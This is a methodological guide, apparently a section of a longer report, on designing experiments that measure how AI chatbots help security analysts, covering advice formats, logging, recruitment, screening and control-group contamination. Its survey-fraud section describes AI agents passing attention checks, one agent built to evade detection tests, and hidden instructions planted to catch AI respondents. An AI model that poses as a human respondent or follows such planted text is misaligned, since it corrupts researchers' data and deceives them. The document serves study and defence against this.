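Fixed advice gives the clearest result, because the researchers know exactly what everyone saw and how much of it was right. Bono's email trial came close to this by showing analysts a tool's verdicts, some of them deliberately switched. However, a single saved set of answers may be unusually good or bad. If errors occur by chance and the model is right on 80% of runs, one run through ten cases has a 12% chance of producing six or fewer right answers and an 11% chance of getting all ten right. Using the majority answer from ten runs would avoid an unlucky set, but it would overstate the accuracy people would get at work, because the majority answer would be right about 97% of the time and people usually ask only once.

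A better approach is to save several complete sets of answers from separate runs and assign participants to the sets at random. Researchers still know everyone's advice in advance, and the conclusion no longer depends on one lucky or unlucky set. Researchers who can use only one set should choose one whose share of correct answers matches the share across repeated runs, and report that they did so.

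Having every participant send the same supplied prompt to a live model removes differences in wording but keeps the effect of sampling. If each person sends it in a new conversation, chance alone determines who gets a right first answer and who gets a wrong one, so comparing the two groups on the same case is almost as good as a small randomised experiment. The comparison stops being fair once participants can ask again, because the more doubtful ones will do so more often.

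Free chat is closest to how most people use a language model, and the measured effect includes whatever goes wrong in the conversation, such as vague questions or refusals. Bean and colleagues used free chat and found that participants did not benefit from much of the models' ability. Some participants won't use the chatbot at all. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping them in their randomly assigned group for the main analysis, an approach called intention-to-treat. The effect on those who used the chatbot is a separate estimate and requires a definition of use, such as consulting the chatbot on more than 80% of tasks.

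Agents are the hardest to control. An agent that investigates an alert chooses which logs to open, and a different choice early on can lead to a different verdict. Each participant's agent should start from an identical copy of the system, with the same permissions and the same limits on time and spending. Researchers can also run the agent beforehand and show everyone its saved report. Every participant then gets the same advice, but the study can no longer measure how well people supervise an agent while it works.

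A reasonable rule is to hold constant whatever the workplace would hold constant. If a company plans to give analysts an "explain this alert" button with a prompt its engineers wrote, the study should supply that prompt. If it plans to give them a chat window, participants should write their own prompts. Fixed advice is best when the question is about people, such as whether they notice a wrong explanation, because the researchers then need to control how often the advice is wrong.

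### Using fixed advice and free chat in two stages

Paskov and colleagues describe a tension between realism and control, in which increasing one tends to reduce the other. A team with enough participants can get some of both by running two experiments on the same cases with the same model version.

In the first stage, participants are randomly assigned to get fixed advice or no AI. In the second, new participants from the same pool get either free chat or no AI. They must be new because the first group has already seen the cases. Each stage needs its own control group because the people who sign up in March may be more skilled than those who sign up in June.

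Suppose the control groups are right 65% of the time in both stages, people with fixed advice 75% and people with free chat 68%. Good advice can evidently improve these judgements, but most of the improvement disappears when people have to obtain the advice themselves. The chat records help to explain why, because they show how often the chatbot's advice was right. If it was right on only 66% of cases, compared with 80% for the fixed advice, people probably lost accuracy by asking poor questions. If both were right on 80%, people who chatted freely got good advice but made less use of it.

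A live conversation could also help people more than a saved text does, because they can challenge the model, ask what an attack would require and supply a missing fact. A disappointing first stage is therefore a weak reason to cancel the second, at least when an organisation wants to know whether to buy the chatbot.

With a large pool of participants, it is simpler to run one study that assigns each person to no AI, fixed advice or free chat. The two kinds of help can then share a control group and be compared directly. Running the fixed-advice study first, however, can expose faulty cases and misleading instructions before the free-chat study, where problems are harder to trace.

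### Preparing and recording the AI

The most practical arrangement is a web page that the researchers control, which sends participants' messages to the model through the provider's API (an interface for other software). Many providers offer dated versions of their models through the API, while the public chatbot may change at any time. The page can start a new conversation for each case, with memory switched off, unless the researchers want to test the effect of carrying information between cases.

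Evertz and colleagues recommend reporting the exact version, how and when the researchers accessed it, the format of the prompts, the settings and any processing of the answers. For a study with participants, that record should also include:

- the full system prompt
- the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, and any setting for how long the model reasons
- whether the model could search the web or run code
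- how much text the model could take in at once, since it may lose part of a long log that someone pastes in.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model's answers more alike but no more likely to be right. If its most probable answer to a case is wrong, nearly everyone who sends the same prompt will get that wrong answer. This setting is also a poor imitation of public chatbots, which normally choose their words with some randomness.

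Before the study, researchers should run every supplied prompt many times and report for each case how often the advice was right, wrong, unclear or a refusal. Twenty runs are too few for a precise figure. If 16 are right, the 95% interval is about 58% to 92%. With 80 right out of 100, it narrows to between 71% and 87%, and the extra runs cost very little compared with recruiting people. For free chat, researchers can collect prompts from a few pilot participants and run those the same way. Repeated runs also reveal unusable answers. Pourhanifeh and colleagues ran each prompt ten times. None of their models ever replied that it could not tell, but in the worst configuration 70% of the outputs were invalid, for instance because they named no STRIDE category or contradicted themselves.

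Running the same test prompts every day of the study will show whether the model has changed. The team should decide in advance what to do if it has, such as pausing recruitment or reporting results separately for the periods before and after the change. Providers also retire old versions, so the team should check that the chosen one will remain available until the last participant has finished. Using a downloaded open model avoids both problems, though it may be weaker than the one analysts use at work.

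The page should log every exchange on every case, including cases the participant judged harmless. Mbaka and Tuma's pilot didn't do this. A useful log contains the full text of each message, the time, any repeated requests, and the participant's answer before and after the advice if the design asks for both. Participants need to know about the logging and agree to it. Whoever marks the logged advice as right or wrong should do so without seeing the participant's final answer.

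All participants should also get the same introduction to the tool, preferably before they are randomly assigned to groups. If only the AI group watches a teacher work through a threat, that group gets extra security training as well as the AI. Teaching everyone first removes this difference, though it may tempt some of the control group to use a chatbot secretly. The introduction should avoid promises about the AI's accuracy, because these could change how much participants trust it. Its length also matters, because a result obtained after ten minutes of instruction applies to people with about that much preparation. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected AI to be of little benefit to a complete novice, but possibly of much more benefit to the same person after six months of learning about AI.

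### Why good prompters are not a fair comparison group

Using the logs to sort the AI group by how well each person prompted can mislead researchers. Suppose the control group is right 70% of the time, the good prompters 82% and the poor prompters 66%. The AI would appear to help people who prompt well by 12 percentage points and harm the others by four.

Both conclusions could be wrong, because people who know a lot about security tend to ask better questions and would also have judged better without help. The table shows invented figures that fit these results, with each group split evenly between good and poor prompters.

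| | Without AI | With AI | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who would prompt well | 80% | 82% | +2 points |
| People who would prompt poorly | 60% | 66% | +6 points |
| Everyone | 70% | 74% | +4 points |

Here the AI helps the poor prompters more. The researchers can't see this, because nobody in the control group wrote a prompt, so they can't tell which of its members would have prompted well. Random assignment made the whole AI group comparable with the whole control group, but the researchers picked out the good prompters afterwards, using behaviour that depends on skill, effort and the difficulty of the cases.

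One sound alternative is to test everyone's prompting before assignment, on cases that aren't in the study. Researchers can then compare good prompters who have the AI with good prompters who don't, and do the same for poor prompters. This shows whether the AI helps one group more than the other, but not whether prompting is the reason, since good prompters may differ from poor ones in other ways. To find that out, researchers have to randomise the prompting itself, for example by giving a random half of the AI group a tested prompt and letting the other half write their own.

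## Recruiting and training students and practitioners

Most participants in experiments on software and security work are students. *The Price of Using Students* (Sjøberg and Bergersen, 2018) examined experiments published in three software engineering journals between 2015 and 2017 and found that only 139 of the 1,752 participants (8%) were professionals. A lecturer can recruit 40 students quite easily, but finding 40 security analysts with two free hours each may take months.

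An experiment with master's students taking a security course gives fairly direct evidence about new recruits, because those students may be junior analysts a year later. Students also suit a trial run before researchers pay professionals to take part, and Mbaka and Tuma used them this way.

Students are a poor substitute for analysts when the judgement depends on experience. A student has never closed 50 false alarms in a row, doesn't know which of a company's systems matter most, and has no settled way of working that a chatbot could speed up or disrupt. Experience can also change how people approach a problem. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015) describes a study in which professional engineers took longer than students to design a playground, mainly because they spent more time defining the problem and gathering information. An analyst with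 that habit might give a chatbot a fuller description of a threat.

### The dispute over students

Researchers have argued for more than 20 years about whether students can stand in for professionals in experiments. In one early comparison, graduate students and project managers judged how ten factors affect the time a project takes, and their answers differed only slightly. In another, students and professionals wrote code of similar quality when both used a technique that was new to them. Falessi and colleagues drew on such results in 2018 to defend experiments with students. *Towards a Methodology for Participant Selection in Software Engineering Experiments* (2021) summarises their view that dividing people into students and professionals is too crude, and that researchers should ask which professionals a particular group of students resembles.

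Sjøberg and Bergersen replied that the skills of students and professionals overlap, so a small study can easily recruit strong students and weak professionals by chance, and finding no difference between them proves little. Their more serious objection is that a tool can help people at one level of skill and harm people at another. In one of Sjøberg's own experiments, working in pairs helped junior developers but made senior ones worse. In another team's study, a set of standard program designs mostly hindered students and helped the most experienced professionals, so researchers who tested only students would have recommended against those designs.

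This objection is especially relevant to AI assistance. A chatbot that explains who can change code on GitHub helps a student who didn't know, but adds nothing for an analyst who did. But when the chatbot is wrong, the analyst is more likely to notice. Skill could therefore make the AI's benefit smaller or larger, depending on how often its advice is new to the user and how often it is wrong.

Three direct comparisons show how hard it is to isolate the effect of being a professional. One of them, *Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments* (Romano, Sferratore and Scanniello, 2025), compared 62 undergraduates with 42 professionals who fixed bugs in the same Java game without AI. The students fixed 55% of their bugs and the professionals 28%. But the students had four bugs to fix and the professionals six, so the averages were 2.2 bugs in 40 minutes and 1.7 bugs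 in 45 minutes. The experimenters also interrupted the professionals three times to ask about their progress, and the students had already had two training sessions and several rounds of bug fixing. The professionals at one of the three offices, who had the shortest careers and the most master's degrees, did not differ significantly from the students. The result reflects recent practice and working conditions more than any general difference between students and professionals.

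*Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2020) used a task closer to security analysis. Participants had 90 minutes to rate 30 vulnerabilities using CVSS, a standard system that calculates a severity score from questions such as whether an attack can come over a network. Their ratings were scored against those of the expert group that maintains CVSS. The participants were 35 computing students with no security training, 19 students with several years of security training, and 19 security professionals with a median of six years' experience.

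The professionals made fewer errors than the untrained students on all seven questions, and the security students made fewer on four. The professionals had no clear overall advantage over the security students, but they were much better at judging whether an attack needs the victim to do something, such as open a file. Their odds of an error on that question (wrong answers divided by right ones) were about a third of either student group's. The two student groups came from different universities, and the professionals had signed up for a course on this scoring system, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of security education or professional experience.

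Experiments on password storage give the best support for using students. In *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers*, Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022) report that developers employed by companies stored passwords more securely than students or freelancers. But explicit instructions to think about security, and programming tools with secure storage built in, affected how securely every group stored passwords. The researchers conclude that studies with students can show which of two conditions leads to safer behaviour, even if not how safely professionals behave.

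This is encouraging, because an experiment on AI assistance also compares two conditions. But a chatbot can mislead people, which a reminder to store passwords securely can hardly do. Researchers who want to apply a result from students to experienced analysts therefore still need evidence on how the AI's effect changes with skill.

### Novices and experts in reverse engineering

*Decompiling the Synergy* is the most detailed attempt to provide that evidence. Basque and colleagues first surveyed 153 people who had used language models in reverse engineering. They then built two programs with the help of 13 experts, none of whom took part in the experiment. One was the encrypted file manager described earlier, and the other was a server that loaded a secret file only for an administrator, whose name and password were hidden in the code.

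Fifty-one survey respondents completed the experiment. Basque and colleagues excluded three of them, one for an empty write-up, one for an irrelevant write-up and one for running a program instead of only reading it. That left 24 self-described experts, who averaged six years' experience, and 24 self-described novices, who were not complete beginners and averaged two years.

Each person analysed both programs in a web browser, in random order, and had AI help with one of them, chosen at random. The AI could summarise a piece of code, suggest names for its parts, identify standard algorithms or look for vulnerabilities, and people could also chat with it freely. Participants then explained in writing how to reach the secret. Over the 109 hours of recorded work, they used the AI 1,517 times.

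Each write-up could earn the seven points for understanding, or eight for a fully correct solution. Two researchers marked all 96 write-ups separately and agreed on 98% of the individual points. One of the server's points was for noticing that the program derived an encryption key from the time of day, which makes the key easy to guess. Three of the server's points and two of the file manager's were for naming standard algorithms, which language models do well. On 13 functions that implemented standard algorithms, the models chose a correct name 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people. The AI could therefore raise a person's score without deepening their understanding of the program.

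Basque and colleagues' main result is for the understanding rate, which is the score divided by the minutes spent. Novices averaged 0.04 points a minute without AI and 0.07 with it, a rise of about 98% when calculated from the unrounded rates (p = 0.03). Experts' rate rose only slightly, and the change was not significant. With the AI, experts spent less time on several standard algorithms but longer on two custom parts of the code.

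A rate can rise because people understand more or because they stop sooner. Someone who earns two points in ten minutes has a rate of 0.2, three times that of someone who earns all eight in two hours. Scores with and without AI would help show which happened, but the paper's figures are confusing. It gives average scores without AI of 3.12 for novices and 4.79 for experts, but averaging the results in its table over both programs, with and without AI, gives the same numbers.

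If the figures are labelled correctly, the AI didn't change average scores, and novices only worked faster. More likely, the figures mix the two conditions by mistake. That would also explain why the paper elsewhere gives the novices' rate without AI as 0.06, close to the midpoint of 0.04 and 0.07. Either way, there is evidence that novices earned points faster with AI, but not that they understood more by the end.

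The AI also misled some participants. Three people reported a buffer overflow in the server, a flaw in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than it can hold. The server had no such flaw, but the AI had suggested it when they asked for vulnerabilities, and they spent at least 231% more time than average on that code. A summary from EURECOM, one of the institutions behind the study, overstates the problem by saying that AI suggestions led people to pursue false ideas in about 20% of sessions. According to the paper, 20 of the 96 write-ups contained a misunderstanding, but ten of those came from people working without AI.

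### Did novices really gain more than experts?

Basque and colleagues test whether novices gained and whether experts gained, but report no test of whether the two gains differ. Their results therefore don't establish that AI helps novices more than experts. Only the novices' gain was statistically significant, but the experts' gain may have been nearly as large and just too uncertain to pass the 5% threshold.

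The table shows how this can happen. The novices' gain is the same size as the one Basque and colleagues reported, and its standard error gives about the same p-value. The experts' figures are invented.

| | Gain from AI (points per 100 minutes) | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 3 | 1.4 | 0.03 |
| Experts | 1 | 1.4 | 0.48 |
| Difference between the gains | 2 | 2.0 | 0.31 |

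The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 6. Novices may have gained much more than experts, or somewhat less. The calculation that answers the question is:

difference in gains = (novices with AI − novices without AI) − (experts with AI − experts without AI)

Percentages can also exaggerate the contrast. A 3-point gain is 75% for someone who starts at 4, but only 38% for someone who starts at 8. Researchers should decide in advance whether to compare gains in points or in per cent.

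Everyone worked once with AI and once without, so Basque and colleagues could have calculated each person's gain from AI, adjusted it for which program had the AI, and compared the average gains of novices and experts. Instead, they used tests designed for separate groups of people, which usually loses much of the precision of a crossover design. They also found no significant difference between novices with AI and experts, but with 24 people in each group, this does not show that AI brought novices up to expert level.

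It is still plausible that novices gain more than experts. Experts averaged under five points out of eight, so they had room to improve, and their small gain is not just a ceiling effect. But the study is good evidence only that GPT-4o and similar models sped up people with about two years' experience.

### Experience and AI at the University of Ljubljana

Fujs, Vavpotič and colleagues (2025) ask in *Selecting Cybersecurity Requirements* whether AI might narrow the gap between more and less experienced people. In May 2025, 23 postgraduates at the University of Ljubljana listed 15 security requirements for a web application they were building on a course. A requirement might be a minimum password length. They picked the six most important and rated each one from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, such as cost and the risk of leaving it out. Twelve students could use any language model they liked, and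 the other 11 could not use one.

The ratings did not differ significantly between students with and without AI. This result does not show whether the AI improved the choice of requirements, because nobody assessed the choices. The students rated their own proposals, so two students who both gave a 4 for risk might have been rating different requirements.

Fujs and colleagues also compared students with no professional experience of software development, one year of it, and two years or more. Five of 48 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, and the paper concludes that experience played a notable role. If experience had no effect, between two and three of the 48 would be expected to be significant by chance, and the probability of five or more would be roughly 9% if the comparisons were independent. The lowest p-value, 0.003, is above the threshold set by the simplest correction for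 48 tests (0.05 ÷ 48, or about 0.001). The median ratings in that comparison also show no steady trend, at 3 for students with no experience, 2 for those with one year and 3 for those with more.

The paper sets out to examine AI access and experience together but tests them separately. Combining them would have split 23 students into six groups of about four. The researchers also decided which students got access to the AI by where they sat, and friends of similar ability may sit together. The study is a useful warning about what a single class can show. Randomly assigning the same students and having outside experts mark the chosen requirements would have produced a small but fair test of the AI.

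### Students who are also being graded

Lecturers have power over their students, so a student may not feel free to refuse to take part in a lecturer's experiment. According to *Ethical Issues in Empirical Studies using Student Subjects* (2021), more than 90% of the researchers surveyed use informed consent and let students withdraw, but published studies rarely mention ethics approval or compensation. Without those details, readers can't tell how free the students were to refuse.

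Pressure can also spoil the data, because a student who feels forced to take part may click through the cases without reading them. These steps reduce the problem:

- Make the exercise part of the course if it teaches something useful, but ask separately for permission to use the data.
- Give the same credit to students who refuse permission. Mbaka and Tuma gave everyone a participation point with a very small effect on the final grade, including students who did not agree to the analysis of their data.
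- Keep the scores out of the grade. Otherwise chance decides who gets help with graded work, and the control group has a strong reason to use a chatbot secretly.
- Have someone who doesn't grade the students collect the consent forms, and hide the names from the lecturer until the grades are final.
- Give the control group the same access to the AI afterwards, before any exam on the material.
- Tell students at the end which threats were fabricated and which AI advice was wrong, so that nobody leaves the course believing either.

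The timing of consent affects the result as well as the ethics. If researchers ask for consent after the exercise, students who struggled without the AI may be more likely to refuse, and the control group's performance will look better than it was. Researchers should ask before they assign anyone to a group, still allow students to withdraw later, and report how many in each group withdrew.

### Training without revealing the cases

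Participants have to understand the task, but training can easily teach them the answers. Mbaka and Tuma used one threat for their walk-through and removed it from the test. Removing it is necessary but may not be enough. If the walk-through explains that only people with write access can change a GitHub repository, it also reveals the answer to every test case that depends on the same fact. It is safer to practise on a different kind of system, such as an online shop, with threats that fail for different reasons.

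The practice set should contain both real and fabricated threats, since people who have seen only real ones may learn to answer "real" by default. Participants should find out whether their practice answers were right, and why. The training should also explain whether "real" means feasible or likely, which Mbaka and Tuma's pilot left unclear.

Everyone should get the same training in the task and the same introduction to the AI, except for any difference the study is testing. Allodi and colleagues gave all three groups the same seminar on the scoring system, because none of the participants had used its current version. Without the seminar, students fresh from a lecture on the subject could have outscored professionals just because the professionals hadn't used the system. In Mbaka and Tuma's pilot, the students with diagrams also saw them during training, so they had more time with the test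 systems than the other students.

A few warm-up cases that don't count toward the results help participants get used to the task. Sjøberg and Bergersen mention a study of 65 professional developers whose performance was stable after a short warm-up. If scores keep rising well into the main cases, the training was too short.

### Finding practitioners

| Route | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
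| Employers, during working hours | Participants do the job now | Managers may choose their best or least busy staff |
| Professional courses and associations | Many specialists in one place | People who sign up may be unusually keen, or unsure of their skills |
| Freelance platforms | Fast, and easy to repeat | People may exaggerate their skills to get paid |
| Personal contacts | Reaches rare experts | Participants may resemble the researchers' own circle |

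Basque and colleagues recruited mainly through personal and professional contacts, and reached experts at six security companies. All their participants had used language models for reverse engineering before, so the study can't show how experts who avoid AI would perform. For researchers recruiting freelancers, *Where to Recruit for Security Development Studies* compares 706 people from six recruitment platforms. It recommends Upwork for practical coding studies, and Amazon's MTurk for larger ones if a survey first screens out unsuitable people. These recommendations are for recruiting developers, who may have no experience of judging alerts or threats.

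An employer that agrees to take part should give the researchers a list of eligible staff so that the researchers can invite people at random. Each person must be free to refuse without their manager finding out, which is easier if the researchers send the invitations and collect the replies themselves.

#### Time and pay

Serafini, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 company developers for *On the Recruitment of Company Developers for Security Studies*. Study length, topic, pay and trust in the researchers all influenced whether the developers would take part. They also worried about the effort and about doing badly on security tasks. An invitation should therefore state the length honestly and explain that the study tests a tool and does not rank participants.

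Allodi and colleagues gave participants 90 minutes to make 30 ratings, and all the professionals finished in time. That is three minutes per rating, and experts usually take two to five. Reverse engineering needs longer. Basque and colleagues' participants averaged about 137 minutes in total and could take a break of any length between programs. For emails or threats, a session of 60 to 90 minutes is a sensible starting point, and a trial run with a few practitioners will show whether the cases fit in that time.

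Replacing a task with a quicker one can change what it measures, so cutting the number of cases is usually a safer way to save time. In *Write, Read, or Fix?* (2024), a study of Python programmers doing encryption tasks, finding or fixing problems in existing code worked less well as a research method than writing code from scratch. However, Naiakshina and colleagues found that freelancers took less time to review code than to write it, and that the two tasks gave similar results about security awareness.

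Sjøberg and Bergersen recommend paying for professionals' time through a contract that compensates their employer for the working hours. Falessi and colleagues regard paying professionals as a serious threat to a study's validity, but Sjøberg and Bergersen have the better argument. Professionals are paid for their normal work, and a study without pay attracts only people willing to give up their spare time. Pay also can't explain a difference between two groups that are paid the same. In Sjøberg and Bergersen's own experiments, about as many professionals failed to turn up as would be off sick on a normal day.

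Basque and colleagues gave a $50 gift card to everyone who finished both programs, or about $22 per hour of recorded work. That is probably well below what an experienced reverse engineer earns. A flat payment for finishing also rewards people who finish quickly, which is a particular concern when the main outcome is points per minute. A small bonus for correct answers would reduce the incentive to rush, as long as the terms are the same with and without the AI.

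Researchers can learn little from earlier studies about what to offer participants. *Engaging Company Developers in Security Research Studies*, by Serafini, Horstmann and Naiakshina, reviewed security studies with developers and found a conspicuous lack of information on pay and study length. Every report should give the amount paid, who received it, the expected and actual time, and how many of the people invited took part.

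#### What the employer may see

An analyst who fears that a manager will see their mistakes has good reason to refuse to take part, or to copy a colleague's answers. Six of the 19 professionals in Allodi and colleagues' study declined to fill in a background questionnaire even though it was anonymous. A written agreement should promise that the employer will get only group results, and none for groups so small that someone could be identified. It should also let the researchers publish whatever they find, and limit the employer's check before publication to confidential details.

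Cases based on invented systems avoid most of the remaining problems. Real alerts from a participant's employer may contain customers' names or reveal weaknesses in the company's defences, and pasting them into an outside chatbot could break the law or a contract. If a study needs real data, the employer may have to approve the AI service and run it on its own systems.

### Measuring skill instead of assuming it

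Job titles and years of experience are weak predictors of performance. Across Sjøberg and Bergersen's own studies, experience correlated with performance at about 0.30, so it accounted for only about 9% of the variation between people. Self-ratings have similar limits. Basque and colleagues let people classify themselves and found that the self-rated experts scored higher on average than the self-rated novices, but some of the experts may have been no better than some of the novices.

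A short test is more convincing, particularly for freelancers, who have a financial reason to overstate their skills. *Identifying Relevant Information Cues for Vulnerability Assessment Using CVSS* (2018) used six technical and six self-assessment questions with 67 students. For a study of threat validation, judging eight or ten short threat descriptions for an unrelated system would take about 15 minutes. All participants should do this without AI before being assigned to a group. This test measures their skill, and simpler questions can screen out people who lack the basic knowledge to take part.

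Researchers should keep test results as scores rather than dividing people into "novices" and "experts", because people just below the cutoff are nearly as skilled as those just above it. Sjøberg and Bergersen make the same point about bands of experience, and suggest measuring students' experience in months because most have less than a year. With individual scores, researchers can estimate whether the AI's benefit rises or falls with skill, though this takes far more participants than estimating the average benefit. They can also include strong students and junior professionals on the same scale, which answers Falessi and colleagues' question about which professionals the students resemble.

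## Checking attention, competence and undeclared AI use

A skill test measures skill only if the participant takes it without help, and a chatbot can now pass most of the tests researchers have used to screen participants. A study needs four separate checks, because someone can pass any three and fail the fourth. The sample questions below are for a study of threat validation.

| Check | Sample question | What a failure shows |
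|---|---|---|
| Attention | "Whatever you think of this threat, choose 'not real' and type the word 'branch' as your reason." | The person wasn't reading at that moment |
| Understanding of the task | "An attack would work, but hardly anyone would bother to try it. Is it 'real' in this study?" | The person is answering a different question from the one the researchers asked |
| Professional competence | "A website shows any invoice whose number you type in, as long as you are logged in. What could a dishonest customer do?" | The person lacks basic security knowledge |
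| Compliance | "On how many cases did you see an answer from an AI tool, including one above your search results?" | A control participant had help that the study meant to withhold |

An experienced analyst who is distracted by a phone call can fail the first question, and a careful student can fail the third. Failures on the second are often the researchers' fault. If a quarter of participants get it wrong, the researchers should rewrite the instructions. They should also explain the instructions again to anyone who fails and let them retry before assigning them to a group. In Mbaka and Tuma's pilot, a question like the second would have shown how many students took "real" to mean "likely".

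Attention checks can also change the behaviour under study. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* (2025) cites research in which the checks made people deliberate more, which could affect performance on thinking tasks. Other research found no effect on answers to rating scales. Both groups should therefore get the same checks at the same points, preferably before the first case.

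### Screening questions before and after ChatGPT

Recruitment platforms mostly take people's word for their skills. In one survey, only 33 of 129 people who said they could program could tell what a few lines of code would print. In response, *Do you really code?* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2021) tried 16 quick multiple-choice questions on 50 programmers and 100 people recruited as non-programmers. All the programmers could identify a function's parameter (the input it takes), but only 13 of the others could. The paper recommends six of the questions for general use. It also tested workers on the platform Clickworker who listed programming as a skill, and 42% fell short.

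Screening for a particular skill ruled out even more people. In *Software Engineering User Study Recruitment on Prolific*, Reid, Wagner and colleagues (2022) wanted people who could program in Node.js. They got 680 responses, found 55 people who met their criteria and held ten sessions by video call.

*Are You a Real Software Engineer?* (Alami, Zahedi and Ernst, 2024) describes recruitment for three studies on Prolific. The first two screened people with questions about working methods and a written comment, and about 48% qualified (436 of 914, then 480 of 1,000). For the third, the researchers worried that people would use ChatGPT. They asked for a short piece of code, an explanation of three kinds of software testing and a story from the person's own work. They read the answers themselves and also asked ChatGPT whether an AI had written them. Of 200 entries, 197 qualified, though 30% of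 people dropped out along the way.

Alami and colleagues suspect that the warning about AI detection deterred unqualified people. It may have, but we would also expect a pass rate of almost 99% if the screening no longer worked, because ChatGPT could have written all three answers. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reviews evidence that AI detectors are unreliable, and short survey answers are especially hard for them. In *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), Alami et al. nevertheless used ChatGPT as a detector again, alongside manual reading, and qualified 353 engineers from a pool capped at 500.

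The best replacement is probably a ten-minute video call. The researcher shows the candidate a threat, asks for a judgement, then changes one fact and asks whether the answer changes. A candidate could still read from a chatbot on a second screen, but it is difficult to keep that up through follow-up questions. For 40 practitioners, the calls take about seven hours of a researcher's time, which is little compared with the cost of recruiting them. Freelancers on Upwork need the call as much as other candidates, although Alami and colleagues note that other researchers had relatively good experiences there.

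### Programs that take surveys

Some participants may be AI programs. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that filled in surveys using OpenAI's o4-mini and a prompt of about 500 words. It passed 99.8% of attention checks in 6,000 trials and could also answer comprehension questions about a short scenario. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, the program typed 17 every time.

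Much weaker models can do this too. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, ran three small open models on a single computer, 200 times each. All three passed the attention checks on the survey's text and image pages in every run, though labels in the web page's code gave away the expected answers to some of the questions. So a correct answer to an attention check is no longer evidence that a person is taking the survey.

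How often this happens is disputed, partly because researchers have counted different things. Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and looked for answers written with AI help. They flagged anyone who both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted something into every open question, or admitted using AI. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents on seven platforms, using five tests that people rarely fail. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports on a third study, which used Prolific's detection tool on about 5,200 responses.

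| | Lowest rate | Rate on Amazon's MTurk |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin: suspected AI-written answers | 8% (Prolific, standard survey) | 84% |
| Zhang and colleagues: failed at least one AI test | 6% (Prolific) | 41% |
| Retraction Watch: text probably not written by a person | under 1% (12 companies combined) | 16% |

Prolific paid for the third study, two of its employees were among the authors, and the participants all had high approval ratings. Westwood declined to take part and objected that outsiders cannot test the detection tool. But Zhang and colleagues had no such tie, and they also found that Prolific's failure rate was not significantly different from the 2.4% among 211 people who took the survey in person. MTurk did much worse in all three studies. It also stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so the older advice to use it for larger studies is out of date.

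The five tests that worked for Zhang and colleagues look for differences between how people and programs behave. One analyses typing speed and rhythm, another asks a question that hardly any person can answer, two hide an instruction in transparent text that only software can read, and the last is Google's reCAPTCHA. They detected every agent whose designer did not know the tests. A designer who did know them built an agent that they never detected, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. At that cost, an agent would still make a profit in a security study that pays practitioners $50.

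A failed test is also weak evidence against an individual. Suppose four of 200 participants are AI agents and the tests catch all four. At a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, the tests will also flag about five of the 196 people, so more than half of those flagged will be innocent. Inviting everyone flagged to a video call is better than rejecting them automatically.

If participants paste a case containing hidden instructions meant to catch undeclared AI use into the study's own chatbot, the chatbot may follow them and give bad advice. Researchers should put these instructions in a screening question that participants answer before they have access to the AI. Security professionals may well spot the instructions and wonder what else the page is doing, so the researchers should explain them afterwards.

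Older checks still catch careless participants. Xu and Malkin included a comprehension question that current chatbots answer easily, yet only 67% of suspected AI users got it right, compared with 91% of other participants. Presumably many of the suspected AI users used a chatbot for the written answers and answered the multiple-choice questions at random.

### When the control group uses AI anyway

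The tests for agents may miss a real person who asks a chatbot about a case and then clicks the answer, which is the greater danger for most security studies. A patient in a drug trial can rarely get the drug without the researchers' help, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out, but anyone in a control group can open a chatbot.

Suppose people are right 60% of the time without AI and 70% with it, a true gain of 10 points. If a fifth of the control group secretly use AI and get the full benefit, the group's average rises to 62% (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 70). The study then finds a gain of only 8 points. In general, if everyone benefits equally:

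measured gain = true gain × (share of AI group using AI − share of control group using AI)

If a tenth of the AI group ignore the AI and a fifth of the control group secretly use it, a true gain of 10 points will appear as 10 × (0.9 − 0.2), or 7 points. Researchers who know both shares can divide 7 by 0.7 to recover the true gain. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends an estimate of this kind as a check on the main result. The estimate is only as accurate as the figure for secret use, which is usually a guess.

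The loss can be worse if the control group has access to a better model than the AI group, which is quite likely when a study uses fixed advice saved months earlier. If the study's advice adds 10 points and the undeclared model adds 20, the measured gain would fall to 6 points if a fifth of the control group used that model, and to zero if half did.

Removing the people who cheated can move the result further from the truth, though some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees propose it as a remedy. The next table continues the first example, with a true gain of 10 points.

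| | If weaker people cheat | If stronger people cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaters' accuracy without AI | 50% | 70% |
| Other controls' accuracy | 62.5% | 57.5% |
| Measured gain, everyone included | 8 points | 8 points |
| Measured gain, cheaters removed | 7.5 points | 12.5 points |

Removing control participants who used AI without declaring it changes who is in the control group, while similar people remain in the AI group. Researchers can't correct this imbalance by removing those people too, because nobody can identify who would have cheated if assigned to the control group.

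#### Search engines

Participants can also break the rule by accident. Search engines now often show an AI-written answer above the links, so someone who looks up branch protection may see one without asking for it. Code editors and office programs have similar features. Telling the control group "don't use AI" is therefore too vague.

To test whether a chatbot adds anything to ordinary working tools, researchers should let the control group keep its usual search engine, including AI answers, and state this in the report. To test what AI adds to reading the documentation, they can give both groups a saved copy of the relevant pages and block the rest of the web. Letting participants search but telling them to ignore the AI answers is the weakest option, because they will read some of those answers before they remember the instruction.

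#### Classmates and colleagues

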